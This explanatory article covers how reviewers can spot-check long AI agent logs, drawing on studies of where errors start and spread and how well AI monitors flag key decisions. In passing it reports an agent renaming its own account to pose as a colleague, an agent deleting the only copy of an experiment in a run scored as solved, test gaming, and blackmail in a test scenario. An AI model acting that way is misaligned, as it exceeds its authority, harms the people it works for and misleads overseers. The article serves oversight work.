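# Where to look when spot-checking long AI agent trajectories

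## What a trajectory contains and what a spot-check is for

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It writes some reasoning, takes an action such as running a command or sending a message, reads the result, and repeats until it finishes or hits a limit. The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, carries out the actions and keeps a log. People now give agents jobs that last hours or days, like repairing a software project or running a series of experiments, and the log of one such job can fill hundreds of pages.

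A reviewer has to decide whether to trust the agent's work. Testing only the end result misses most of what the agent did, including any damage along the way, and reading the whole log takes more time than most reviewers have. In a *spot-check*, the reviewer reads only selected parts of the log. Accountants and factory inspectors have long worked this way, but agent logs are harder to sample than invoices because the steps depend on one another. One bad step can make the next eighty pointless, and the problem may only show up long after the step that caused it.

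### One run from start to finish

*TheAgentCompany* (2024) is a benchmark that puts agents to work in a simulated software company, with a chat system, file storage and colleagues played by a language model. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) retell one of its runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The agent has to get the location of a code repository from a colleague, Alex Turner, through the company chat, then copy the repository and start a server. It has administrator rights in the chat. It opens the user administration page and renames its own account "Alex Turner". Next it writes to Alex with its question, but the message goes to somebody else in the company. The last 81 turns are all alike: the agent notes that no answer has come yet and carries on waiting. The run ends after 22 minutes with no repository, no server, and the account still under its false name. (The short account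 in *TheAgentCompany* itself differs on one point: there the agent renames another user.)

A run's *trajectory* is its full ordered record, from the task the agent received to its last output. Wang and colleagues write it as an alternating sequence of states, actions and observations: x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂ and so on to a final state x_T. A state covers both the agent and the systems it works on. A log captures the actions and observations but only partly captures the states. For example, a reviewer of this run sees only the parts of the company's user directory that the agent opened.

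One turn of the loop is a *step*. It consists of the agent's stated reasoning, the action it took, and the *tool output* it got back. The tool output might be a file's contents, a test result, an error message or, in this run, a page of the chat. The *final artifact* is whatever the run delivers, such as code, a report, an answer or a changed system, along with the agent's closing message. Here it should have been a copied repository and a running server.

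The log of the renamed-account run contains 201 events, 98 of which are actions by the agent. Only two of those actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. The run was long in both turns and time, but nearly everything that matters in it happened at those two points.

A reviewer also needs the task text, which is part of the trajectory. The renaming doesn't look like a malfunction, since the command worked. It was wrong because the task gave the agent no authority to edit the user directory. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a reviewer needs the full instructions and constraints, as well as the actions, to classify the behaviour of agents that game their tests.

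### Where a run goes wrong and where it shows

The *first mistake* is the earliest step that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs for *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They count a step as an error only if the agent commits to something in it rather than just reading, the choice was wrong given what the agent knew then, and it sends the task away from any path that could still solve it. Two people independently looked for the first such step in every run. Their agreement on which step it was had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good agreement, but reasonable people could still choose different steps.

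In the renamed-account run, the obvious candidate is the agent's decision to rename an account when it could have searched the directory, and Wang and colleagues place the origin there. The last part of the test takes some judgment, because the agent could still have searched the directory afterwards, though it never did.

A run can contain an error and still succeed because a later step offsets it, a possibility Rahman and colleagues allow for. For runs that fail, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) formally define the *decisive step* in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* as the earliest step where correcting the agent's action would have made the run succeed. Their definition keeps everything before that step unchanged and lets the later steps follow from the correction.

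The definition gives a slightly awkward result for the renamed account. It labels the renaming as the decisive error, because searching the directory instead would probably have rescued the run. Sending the question to the real Alex Turner after the renaming might well have rescued it too, but that correction comes at a later step. A reviewer who cares about the company's user records would object to the renaming even in a run that ended with a working server. Wang and colleagues distinguish completing the task from completing it using only authorised actions.

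All of this is a thought experiment unless somebody reruns the agent. *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of failed coding runs, did this for 30 cases. Its annotators wrote a corrected version of the step they had marked, without looking at the reference solution, and resumed the agent from there. All 30 resumed runs succeeded. This supports the labels but doesn't show that the marked step was the only possible cause, as the paper notes.

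The *symptom* is the point at which an error becomes visible. In the renamed-account run, it is the waiting. Two tool outputs had also shown evidence of the error, but the agent acted on neither. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) label three points in a run: the decisive error, the point of no return, and the first visible sign. In their illustrative example, these come at steps 4, 7 and 14. "No return" means only that they saw no recovery afterwards, since nobody can show that recovery was impossible. A reviewer who read the log from step 14 onward would miss both the decisive error and the point of no return.

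### Why nobody reads the whole record

The renamed-account run is small compared with the single research run that Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) analyzed in *Transect*, which presents a reviewing tool of the same name. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The research run came from the evaluations in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), where an agent works for days on the research question of an unpublished paper and has to write its own paper.

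The agents in that one run produced almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A lead agent, the orchestrator, made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents, which generated 89% of the text. A human operator sent 57 messages. The harness condensed the orchestrator's context eight times to make room, so a reader also has to track what information the orchestrator still had at each point.

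At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading all of that would take about 650 hours, or sixteen working weeks. Skipping the sub-agents would cut this to around 70 hours but miss most of the work. Pilditch and colleagues also count 922 instances in which one agent session opened a file that another had written, and a reviewer may have to follow several of them to find where a number in the final paper came from.

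Judging steps is slower than reading them. Three experts working with Zhang and colleagues spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labelling 184 failed runs, a total of about 27 minutes of expert time per run. Most of those runs were short, with a median of around ten steps in the larger part of the collection. Even so, the experts marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. Zhao and colleagues had more than 63,000 steps to label and judged purely manual labelling too expensive, so they had a language model draft the labels and two people check them.

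More time spent reviewing would not fix everything. Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who felt confident but missed silent defects. They had run generic checks that could not have exposed those defects.

### Three purposes, three samples

What a reviewer should open depends on what the review is for, and the purposes pull in different directions.

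A reviewer may want to estimate how often an agent errs, perhaps to compare two models or decide whether to deploy one. The sample then has to be representative, so it should be drawn at random. The reviewer also has to decide what counts as one error. The 81 turns of waiting could be 81 errors, one long error, or the aftermath of an error already counted, and the error rate per step will differ greatly depending on that choice.

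Catching harmful runs is closer to a search, because most runs are harmless and reviewing a representative sample would mostly be wasted effort. In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. Such events are rare, so a person can easily check the suspected cases and discard false alarms, and the search should above all avoid missing real ones. It also has to cover runs that passed their tests. Rahman and colleagues describe a run that was scored as solved even though the agent, short of disk space, had cleared a directory holding the only copy of a long experiment.

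When a run is already known to have failed and the aim is to find the cause, the reviewer only has to choose which steps to read. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* points out that a transcript can show why an agent failed, which is worth knowing because the reason may be a software bug or a refusal that has little to do with the agent's ability. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests reading about five turns either side of a moment of interest. That is sensible if the moment is well chosen, but in the renamed-account run, the turns around the last one show only the agent waiting.

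*Recall* is the share of bad cases that a check flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of good cases that it flags wrongly. Suppose 10 runs out of 1,000 did some harm, and a *monitor*, an AI model that reads trajectories and flags steps or runs for people to review, has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 9 of the harmful runs and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones. A reviewer who opens those 59 runs finds 90% of the harmful runs by reading about 6% of the total, so the monitor works well for catching harm. But its flag rate is a poor estimate of how often the agent does harm, because it flags 5.9% of runs when only 1% are harmful. A random sample of 100 runs gives an unbiased but rough estimate of the harm rate, though about one time in three it contains no harmful runs.

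Real monitors make both kinds of error, in proportions that vary by model. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models simply whether a run had failed, and each tended either to flag too many good runs or to miss real failures. Recall is harder to measure because missed cases don't appear among the flagged ones. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise reviewers to sample from the unflagged cases too.

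### Before or after the action takes effect

A reviewer can refuse the renaming before the harness executes it, but by the next morning can only restore the account's name, apologise to the colleague and perhaps take away the agent's administrator rights. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction between controls that constrain an action before it occurs and those, such as rollback and compensation, that deal with its effects. Resetting the agent to an earlier point in its run would not have helped the company, because the renamed account is in a system outside the agent.

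Checking beforehand means the agent has to stop while a reviewer decides with less evidence, since there is no final artifact yet and the symptom may be fifty steps ahead. Zhao and colleagues simulated this with a monitor that read only the first part of a run and had to predict, without knowing the outcome, whether the run was already beyond recovery. A live reviewer can look for a first mistake, because that label depends only on what the agent knew at the time, but can identify the decisive step only after the run has failed.

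Reviewing trajectories after the fact is suited to measuring error rates and looking for causes, because a day's delay matters little for either. It is too late to prevent harm in the trajectory under review, but it may prevent harm in the next one.

### Places to look

With time for perhaps a dozen steps out of several hundred, a reviewer has these candidates:

- Plans and other decision points, where a wrong turn may be visible as the agent takes it, like the choice to rename an account.
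- Irreversible actions, meaning those whose effects nobody can undo or compensate afterwards, such as a permanent deletion or a sent payment: these could expose harm that a successful result would cover up.
- Tool outputs, which may contradict what the agent goes on to claim or assume.
- The final artifact, for whether the run delivered what the task asked for.
- Steps that a monitor flags, which may lead to trouble in parts of the log the reviewer would never have opened.
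- Steps drawn at random, for how common errors are, including kinds that nobody thought to look for.

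## How errors start and spread through a run

Which of these places a reviewer should check depends on where errors begin, how many steps pass before they show, and how often the agent corrects them itself. Several groups have labelled runs step by step to find out, and two of them conclude that errors start early. That finding holds for some kinds of work, but it gives reviewers less reason to read the beginning of the log than it seems to.

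### One silent error

Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose history the program git tracks. At step 2, the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing and didn't move the agent into the repository, but the agent assumed it had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. Steps 7 to 22 produced no error message. At step 23, the agent tried to add the finished pages to the repository, and git returned an error because there was no repository in that folder.

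The *onset* of this error is step 2, where one more command would have shown the agent its location. The following steps, up to 22, are *propagation*, in which the agent writes ordinary web pages and puts each one in the wrong place. The symptom appears at step 23. *Recovery* means that the agent corrects or works around an error and still completes the task. Recovery would have been easy at step 3. Moving the finished pages at step 23 seems feasible too, but the run failed.

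A *root error* is a wrong step that no earlier wrong step caused, like the unchecked assumption at step 2. A *cascade error* is a wrong step caused by an earlier one, like each misplaced page. Step 15 of this run looks like good work to a reviewer who opens it. To notice the error, they would have to know which folder the agent was in, and the best clue to that is an empty tool output thirteen steps earlier.

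### Who labelled what

Three studies supply most of the numbers, and they differ in what they labelled and who did the labelling.

Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs from three benchmarks: 1,851 from Terminal-Bench, where agents solve tasks at a command line; 565 from SWE-bench, where agents repair real software projects; and 102 from BixBench, a set of biological data analyses. They call these computer use, software engineering and science. For the first two, every step has a label, correct or incorrect, which the team took from existing collections and then checked and standardised. For science, only the first mistake is labelled. People decided which steps were wrong, and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then sorted the 6,967 wrong steps into root and cascade errors. A second model agreed with that sorting at a kappa of 0.64, so the root and cascade figures are less certain than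 the step labels.

Zhao and colleagues ran or collected attempts at 89 tasks, all from Terminal-Bench, by seven models in three harnesses. This left 1,794 usable runs, of which 1,184 failed. Two people read each failed run in full and checked labels drafted by Claude Opus 4.6. They agreed almost perfectly on the timing, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94, but the figure is probably inflated because both were correcting the same draft.

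The 95 failed runs in the study by Wang and colleagues come from multi-agent systems, and 88 of them belong to a collection that Zhang and colleagues had already labelled by hand. For the study by Wang and colleagues, a separate instance of Claude read the whole trajectory of each run and filled in 38 fields according to a written protocol. Wang and colleagues report no human agreement for these records. Their main outside check compares the records with the older human labels, which Claude did not use.

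The three papers' evidence is not fully independent, because Rahman's and Zhao's teams both used the same public release of terminal runs. Where they agree about command-line work, they are partly describing the same data. The agents studied are also becoming outdated. In Zhao and colleagues' data, agents passed 19% to 45% of their tasks, depending on the model and harness. Rahman and colleagues list a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 82% on a later version of the benchmark. A stronger agent fails less often, and its remaining failures may not begin in the same places.

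### Where errors begin

| Runs | What the label marks | Median position | Median run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, software engineering | First mistake | Step 14 | 23 steps |
| Rahman and colleagues, computer use | First mistake | Step 7 | 24 steps |
| Rahman and colleagues, science | First mistake | Step 2.5 | 9.5 steps |
| Zhao and colleagues, command line | Decisive step | Step 7 | 27 steps |
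| Wang and colleagues, multi-agent | Earliest fault that led to the failure | 0.18 of the run | 9 or 33 steps, depending on the system |

All rows cover failed runs. The trouble typically starts within the first third of a command-line run and past the middle of a software engineering run. Comparing a median step with a median length is rough, but the averages show the same pattern, with trouble starting at step 17.8 of 27.8 in software engineering and step 12.4 of 34.8 in computer use.

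The definition of a mistake may explain some of this difference. An agent repairing unfamiliar software often begins by reading files, and Rahman and colleagues don't count a step that only reads files as a mistake, even if the agent chose the files poorly.

How early a run goes wrong also depends on the type of system. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked for the *critical step*, the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. They labelled 170 failed runs by hand, then applied their automated tool to 1,022 multi-agent runs from a public collection. The tool placed critical steps early in AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, and later in Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs other agents that browse the web, read files and write code. Only the direction of that result is worth much, because the tool identified the right step in just 36% of the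 Magentic-One runs with human labels.

How long an error stays hidden depends on what counts as its symptom. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the median decisive step is step 7, the median point of no return is about step 12, and the first visible sign, in runs that had one, comes at about step 16. Wang and colleagues find a much longer delay relative to run length, with a median gap of 0.67 of the run between origin and symptom. But they define the symptom as the step where the agent delivers its failing output as final, or where the run ends, so an early origin almost automatically gives a long gap. A reader might have spotted the error well before the symptom step. The median gap was 5.5 steps, because many of the runs were short, and the longest was 126.

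### From one wrong step to the next

Errors cluster. Rahman and colleagues found that in software engineering, a step is wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures are 5.3% and 58.1%. All four figures come directly from the step labels, without an AI judge.

These are jumps of roughly 14 and 11 times, but a wrong step doesn't necessarily make the next one that much likelier to be wrong. The comparison pools all the runs, and the 55% of runs in these two domains that have no wrong steps contribute many correct steps followed by correct steps. Some of the jump therefore reflects differences between runs, such as how hard the task was.

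The paper's totals allow a rough correction. If runs with at least one wrong step are as long as the failed runs in the table above, the chance of an error after a correct step in those runs is about 7% in software engineering and 12% in computer use. An error is still five or six times as likely after a wrong step. That ratio is roughly an upper limit on the effect of a wrong step, since some flawed runs have higher error rates throughout.

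The same probabilities give the average length of a streak of wrong steps. If a wrong step is followed by another with probability *q*, the average streak lasts 1/(1 − *q*) steps, which is 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. Between these short streaks, annotators accept the agent's steps as correct, though the agent may be working in the wrong folder.

The probabilities also apply backwards, because they describe the same pairs of neighbouring steps. When a reviewer finds a wrong step, the step before it was also wrong in about 40% of cases in software engineering and 58% in computer use. Reading back a step or two will often reveal where the burst started, but something much earlier may have caused the burst.

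Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *RECAPA*, propose a measure for such longer effects. Their error propagation rate at a lag of *k* steps is

EPR_k = P(step t+k is wrong | step t is wrong) − P(step t+k is wrong | step t is correct).

For *k* = 1, Rahman and colleagues' figures give 0.37 in software engineering and 0.53 in computer use. If each step depended only on the one before, the effect would shrink by the same factor at every step and be below 0.002 after ten. At a lag of ten, Zeng and colleagues measured values of around 0.3 for two general-purpose models and above 0.45 for a third on simulated household tasks. The settings aren't really comparable, and Zeng and colleagues also count a departure from the reference solution as an error, so an agent that has strayed can go on being wrong for a long time. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that errors persist through more than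 the previous step, for example through a changed file or a false belief that the agent keeps using.

Wang and colleagues traced how errors spread in each run. Agents typically reused an error at five recorded points between its origin and the symptom. In a common path, one agent records a wrong belief in its notes and then messages it to another agent, which acts on it. Invented facts surfaced a median of 5 steps after their origin, compared with 8.5 for misread tool outputs, though only ten runs involved misread outputs.

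As a run goes on, a larger share of its mistakes are cascade errors, which result from earlier mistakes, and a smaller share are root errors, which are new. Failed commands are mostly cascade errors, while faulty reasoning is more often a root error. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, root errors make up 58% of the mistakes in the first third, 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last. But the total number of mistakes rises from each third to the next, so the last third still contains plenty of root errors that a reviewer who stopped after the opening would miss.

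Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *AgentEval*, report a similar pattern in 450 business workflows of about four to six steps, where 63% of failing steps were cascade errors. Their software labels a failing step a cascade error if any step that feeds into it also failed, so it can't distinguish a cascade from two separate errors in a row. To test whether the errors were really cascading, they took 30 failing runs, replaced the output of the supposed root error with a correct one, and scored the later steps again. The later steps improved in 26 runs. An AI judge did the scoring with the corrected input in view, so the result mixes real improvement with the judge's response to better context. It is still more direct evidence that errors cause other errors than the step-to-step probabilities are.

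### When agents recover

Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if the agent makes a mistake but still solves the task. This happened in 30.5% of the 1,122 runs with a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. They attribute the difference to feedback, since software projects have tests that fail when the code is wrong and pass once the agent fixes it. The measure overstates recovery because it includes runs where the agent never repaired the mistake but the mistake didn't affect the outcome.

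Within each domain, agents that acknowledged the mistake in their reasoning recovered about as often as agents that didn't, with rates within two percentage points of each other. A remark such as "that was wrong, let me fix it" is therefore poor evidence that the agent fixed anything.

Zhao and colleagues also found that in 71% of successful runs, the agent had repaired at least one error. These repairs took a median of 5 steps, against 12 for failed attempts. After a decisive error, the median window before the point of no return was a single step, and 39% of failed runs had no window. (The medians of 7 and 12 given earlier are five steps apart, but they come from separate distributions, and the typical gap within one run is smaller.) However, 239 failed runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

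They also report that 92% of successful runs responded to at least one error signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs. Some of this gap probably reflects a difference in how the agents behave, but the comparison also favors successful runs. A successful run never reaches that point, so its agent has the entire run in which to respond, while the agent in a failed run may have had only one step.

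In 34 of the 95 failed runs studied by Wang and colleagues, the system responded to the fault in some way, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the fault, and none removed all of it. A fully repaired fault could not have appeared in this count, because the study covered only failed runs and traced only faults that led to the failure. Typically, the new plan changes the next action but keeps the belief that caused the problem, and the problem returns in another form.

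Most agents carry on working after the point of no return. Zhao and colleagues found that in 24% of failed runs, the agent mainly tried to repair the wrong problem, and those runs account for 39% of all the steps wasted after that point. The agent in these runs typically spent another 21 steps on the wrong problem. The second half of a failed run's log can therefore be full of sensible-looking debugging aimed at the wrong cause. This debugging is a good sign that something went wrong earlier, but a reviewer who accepts the agent's diagnosis will look for the error in the wrong place.

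### Why the first mistake and the decisive step can differ

The first mistake is often also the decisive step. When it isn't, the agent has usually either written down something false and only acted on it later, or made an early mistake and repaired it.

Wang and colleagues marked the *origin*, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure, in 88 of their runs where people had already marked the decisive step. The two were the same step in 40 runs. In 37, the origin came earlier, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or a list of supposed facts already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on. A reviewer who stops at the decisive step in such a run will find the bad action but may miss the reason for it.

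The origin came later in the remaining 11 runs. Wang and colleagues checked each by hand. In most, the step that people had marked as decisive was a real error, but the agents repaired it and a different fault made the run fail. Labelling errors on either side may also explain some of the disagreement. The two labels were within one step of each other in 66% of the short runs but only 45% of the long ones, as one would expect if long runs are both more complicated and harder to label.

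Barke and colleagues give an example from the same collection, in which a multi-agent system had to download and search a PDF. The original label places the failure at step 3, where the web-browsing agent could not access the document. The orchestrator then gave the job to the file-reading agent, which downloaded a file. At step 33 that agent tried to open a path that did not exist, and the run never recovered. Someone using the original label to fix the system would improve its web access but not correct the fault that ended this run.

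An early failure can also lead to many later ones. In another run of the same system, Barke and colleagues marked 22 separate failures between steps 5 and 120 and traced the whole series to the failure at step 5. The agent kept failing to find the arrival times it needed, then repeatedly tried to get them by email. Among their 44 Magentic-One runs, 68% contained at least two failures, so a reviewer who finds one mistake in a long run should not assume it is the one that mattered. The reviewer should next check whether the agent later repaired it.

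### Should a reviewer read the beginning?

For command-line work, the beginning of a run is a reasonable place to start checking. Half of the decisive steps in Zhao and colleagues' failed runs came by step 7, and the median run had 27 steps. Reading about the first quarter of a typical run would cover half of the decisive steps, around twice as many as reading the same number of random steps. In software engineering, a reviewer would have to read the first 14 steps of a typical 23-step run to cover half of the first mistakes, and 14 random steps would cover slightly more.

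Even in command-line runs, half of the errors come after the opening. Rahman and colleagues found first mistakes scattered over a wide range of positions in both domains, and point out that no fixed guess about the position would work. A reader who checks the right step may still miss the mistake. In the website run, the reader would see an empty tool output at step 2 and would have to suspect it. AI judges given the whole run identified the exact first mistake in fewer than a third of the software and computer-use runs.

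Early errors that the agent repairs create the opposite problem, a false alarm. Among all 2,518 runs, 69% of those with an identifiable first mistake failed, but so did 42% of those without one. Finding a mistake near the start should make a reviewer more suspicious, but rejecting every run with one would throw out a lot of good work. In software engineering, an early mistake is very weak evidence of failure, since agents usually solved the task anyway.

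The largest difficulty is that annotators could not identify a single first mistake in 588 runs, or 43% of the failures that Rahman and colleagues studied. The share was 50% in software engineering, 43% in computer use and 28% in science. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually over several weak decisions. Their definition of a first mistake probably adds to the number, since an agent that makes sensible attempts and runs out of ideas may never take a step that was clearly wrong at the time.

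How common such failures are also depends on the instructions given to annotators. Zhao and colleagues marked a decisive step in each of their 1,184 failed runs, although many of those runs came from the same source. Someone who has to name a turning point will usually find a candidate. That may be good enough for sorting failures into types, but a reviewer looking for something to fix could repair only one of five weak decisions.

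Even a run with a clear origin of failure can have more than one. In 26 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a second, independent fault also carried through to the failure. Correcting the first fault would not necessarily have saved those runs, and a reviewer who stopped at the first convincing error would have missed the second.

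## Plans, changes of approach and other decision points

A step's position in the trajectory is only a rough guide to whether it matters, so a reviewer can also choose steps by what the agent does in them. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a researcher who asks an agent why chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason in writing before it answers, helps on some tests and not on others. By the next morning the agent has processed more than 120 papers, run 46 experiments and produced 166 reports. It has also cut the models under study from six families to two and chosen a scoring threshold that throws out partly correct answers. The researcher can skip most of the log, but will misread the findings without knowing about those two choices.

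A *decision point* is a step where the agent commits to something that later steps depend on. It may be a plan, an assumption about the files or software, a reading of the task, a handoff to another agent, or a claim that the work is complete. The 46 experiments are mostly routine execution, because they follow from choices the agent had already made. Routine steps can go wrong too, but an invalid command usually returns an error immediately, whereas a bad scoring threshold still produces a number and no error.

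What counts as a decision is loosely defined, partly because agents don't announce every commitment. The agent that built its website in the wrong folder assumed that a command had worked and never decided to use that folder. *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (2026) includes such implicit assumptions among the decisions that may need scrutiny, and leaves open which of them need human judgment. It also separates the question of whether a decision influenced the outcome from whether the outcome is acceptable, which a reviewer can easily confuse.

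### Why start with decisions

Wrong decisions make up a larger share of first mistakes than of mistakes overall. Rahman and colleagues sorted mistakes into ten families and found that planning and reasoning errors make up 35% of all mistakes but 46% of first mistakes. Bad actions, such as invalid commands or repeats of something that has already failed, make up 45% of all mistakes but 24% of first mistakes. By these counts, about one in five planning or reasoning errors is the first mistake of its run, compared with one in twelve bad actions.

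The table shows what share of each family are root errors. The last column combines the first two to estimate where root errors come from.

| Family of mistake | Share of all mistakes | Root errors within the family | Estimated share of all root errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 45.1% | 35% | 35% |
| Planning and strategy | 24.0% | 46% | 24% |
| Reasoning | 10.8% | 69% | 16% |
| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 75% | 11% |
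| Judging its own progress | 4.3% | 19% | 2% |
| Ending the task | 2.7% | 62% | 4% |
| Verification and testing | 2.6% | 43% | 2% |
| Perception | 1.5% | 51% | 2% |
| Memory | 1.2% | 74% | 2% |
| Output and formatting | 0.9% | 68% | 1% |

Most bad actions are cascade errors, but bad actions are so common that they still make up the largest share of root errors. More than half of planning errors are also cascade errors, such as when an agent misdiagnoses a bug and then plans the wrong repair. A reviewer who looked only for bad plans and bad reasoning could find about 40% of the root errors. Decision points cover somewhat more than that, because they also include unchecked assumptions from the tools and environment family, such as that a program is installed, and false claims of completion from the family for ending the task.

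The two AI judges agreed on the family at a kappa of 0.66, so small differences between rows mean little. The check's efficiency also depends on how many of the correct steps contain a decision, which Rahman and colleagues don't report. If half of all steps contained one, opening only those steps would save a reviewer little time.

In 13 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error was already present when the agents received the task. Ten of these came from a system in which a manager agent assembles a team of experts and passes on the user's question. The manager garbled the question or substituted another, so the experts never saw the real one. Later checks are a weak defence against this, since a verifier with the wrong brief can only confirm an answer to the wrong question. A reviewer can catch the error by comparing the user's request with the manager's version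 of it.

The most common kind of fault across all 95 runs (42%) was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. More faults began while agents were executing actions (34 runs) than while they were planning (24), though in 26 of those 34 runs the first thing to go wrong was a plan, a belief or a recorded fact. In 56 runs the fault lay in the plan, the brief or a rule for when to stop, so restarting from an earlier checkpoint would repeat it unless someone found the bad decision and changed it.

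Replaying a run is a more direct way to measure how much a step matters. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats each action a_k as a random draw from π(· | s_k), the model's probabilities over possible actions given its context s_k at step k. The experimenter returns to step k, draws a new action from the same probabilities, and lets the agent finish the task, repeating this K times to get a distribution of final scores between 0 and 1. A step matters more to the outcome when these scores depend more on the redrawn action. The later steps are also redrawn, which adds variation unrelated to step k, so the paper proposes a rule for separating the two sources of variation.

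Similar experiments on the written reasoning of language models support the focus on plans. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that in two small reasoning models, high-level organising sentences structured the reasoning more than sentences that carried out low-level computation. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that critical planning statements are hard to remove but have large effects when removed. In the same experiments, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether a model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, so the most alarming sentence in a log may have little influence on what the agent does. These results concern sentences within a stretch of reasoning, and steps in a run of several hundred may behave differently.

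### Can a monitor pick out the decision that matters?

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) test whether AI monitors can recognise decisions that a user ought to check. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 cases each. For SpecGAP, they delete several requirements from a software project's task document, and the monitor has to work out from the code which choices the document no longer settles. SilentSwap contains code changes that contradict the document but pass the existing tests. FeedbackTrace uses trajectories from real work.

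The 100 FeedbackTrace cases come from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between users and coding agents. In each case, the user objected to something the agent had done, for example by correcting it or rejecting its approach. Sun and colleagues traced the objection back to the agent's decision and cut off the log just before the user objected. In their example, the agent decides on a clean-up that could delete saved data the user wants to keep. The monitor reads the log up to the cut and names the one decision the user most needs to confirm, along with one or two pieces of evidence from the log.

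Three metrics, all from 0 to 1, measure how well it does:

- *Verification point alignment* (VPA) is about the decision itself. The monitor scores 1 for an answer equivalent to the reference, 0.5 for an incomplete account of the same decision, and 0 otherwise.
- *Evidence support score* (ESS) is 1 if the cited evidence directly proves everything in the reference answer, 0.5 if it supports the answer only partly or indirectly, and 0 if it gives no valid support.
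- *Evidence hit rate* (EHR) is the share of cases in which the monitor cites at least one of the exact pieces of evidence in the reference answer.

Results for the first two metrics are averages of scores from two AI judges. Each monitor worked once from the raw chronological log and once from an *evidence graph*. A fixed program builds the graph by grouping each user request with the actions and replies that belong to it and linking related tasks.

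| Monitor | VPA, raw log → graph | ESS, raw log → graph | EHR, raw log → graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.460 → 0.485 | 0.545 → 0.560 | 0.530 → 0.570 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.513 → 0.508 | 0.588 → 0.565 | 0.540 → 0.580 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.480 → 0.493 | 0.533 → 0.585 | 0.550 → 0.610 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.378 → 0.480 | 0.450 → 0.573 | 0.480 → 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.415 → 0.480 | 0.453 → 0.550 | 0.540 → 0.600 |
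| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.258 → 0.280 | 0.345 → 0.365 | 0.340 → 0.370 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.420 → 0.505 | 0.518 → 0.598 | 0.550 → 0.610 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.443 → 0.518 | 0.463 → 0.560 | 0.510 → 0.570 |

The graph helps in 22 of the 24 comparisons, usually by a few percentage points. Even with the graph, no monitor scores much above 50% for naming the decision. All eight monitors ran with reasoning turned off or set low, so they would probably score higher with more reasoning.

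Long logs are harder to monitor. For three of the monitors, the average evidence hit rate on the raw log fell from 0.667 in the shortest third of sessions to 0.422 in the longest third, where the median log had about 86,000 tokens. The graph raised the rate for the longest third to 0.530.

These scores also assume that the session is already known to contain a decision to find. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues gave three monitors 50 sessions that contained such a decision and 50 that didn't. GPT-5.6 Luna, reading the raw log, flagged nearly everything: 90% of the first group and 88% of the second. GLM-5.3 with the graph had the lowest false-alarm rate, 16%, but it flagged only 54% of the sessions that contained a decision.

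Sun and colleagues reviewed the decisions the monitor missed and found that the relevant events were in its input every time, as expected in a test that gives it the whole log. The difficulty was therefore in judging which decision mattered. People might do better or worse at this. Human reviewers confirmed the reference answers in 93 of the 100 sessions, but they had read the user's objection first. The test also leaves out bad decisions that no user noticed, which are the most important ones for a spot-check to find.

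### Finding turning points in a long log

A reviewer who can't rely on a monitor to identify the decision can still use software to narrow the search. Transect, the reviewing tool from Pilditch and colleagues, numbers the main agent's outputs in order and lines up other events against them. It takes events such as sub-agent launches, messages from the human operator, and compactions (points where the harness condensed the agent's context) directly from the log, without AI judgment. An AI judge then labels activity using categories the reviewer lists in advance, such as benchmark construction or manuscript write-up. Transect merges neighbouring outputs with the same label into a *phase*, and the reviewer can go from any label to the original text.

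In the research run described earlier, this turned 580 orchestrator outputs into 129 phases. The start of a phase is a reasonable place to look for a change of approach, but a reviewer with time for a dozen steps can't check all 129. One option is to open only the first phase of each activity that the conclusions depend on. For example, the agent is likely to choose its test data at the start of benchmark construction.

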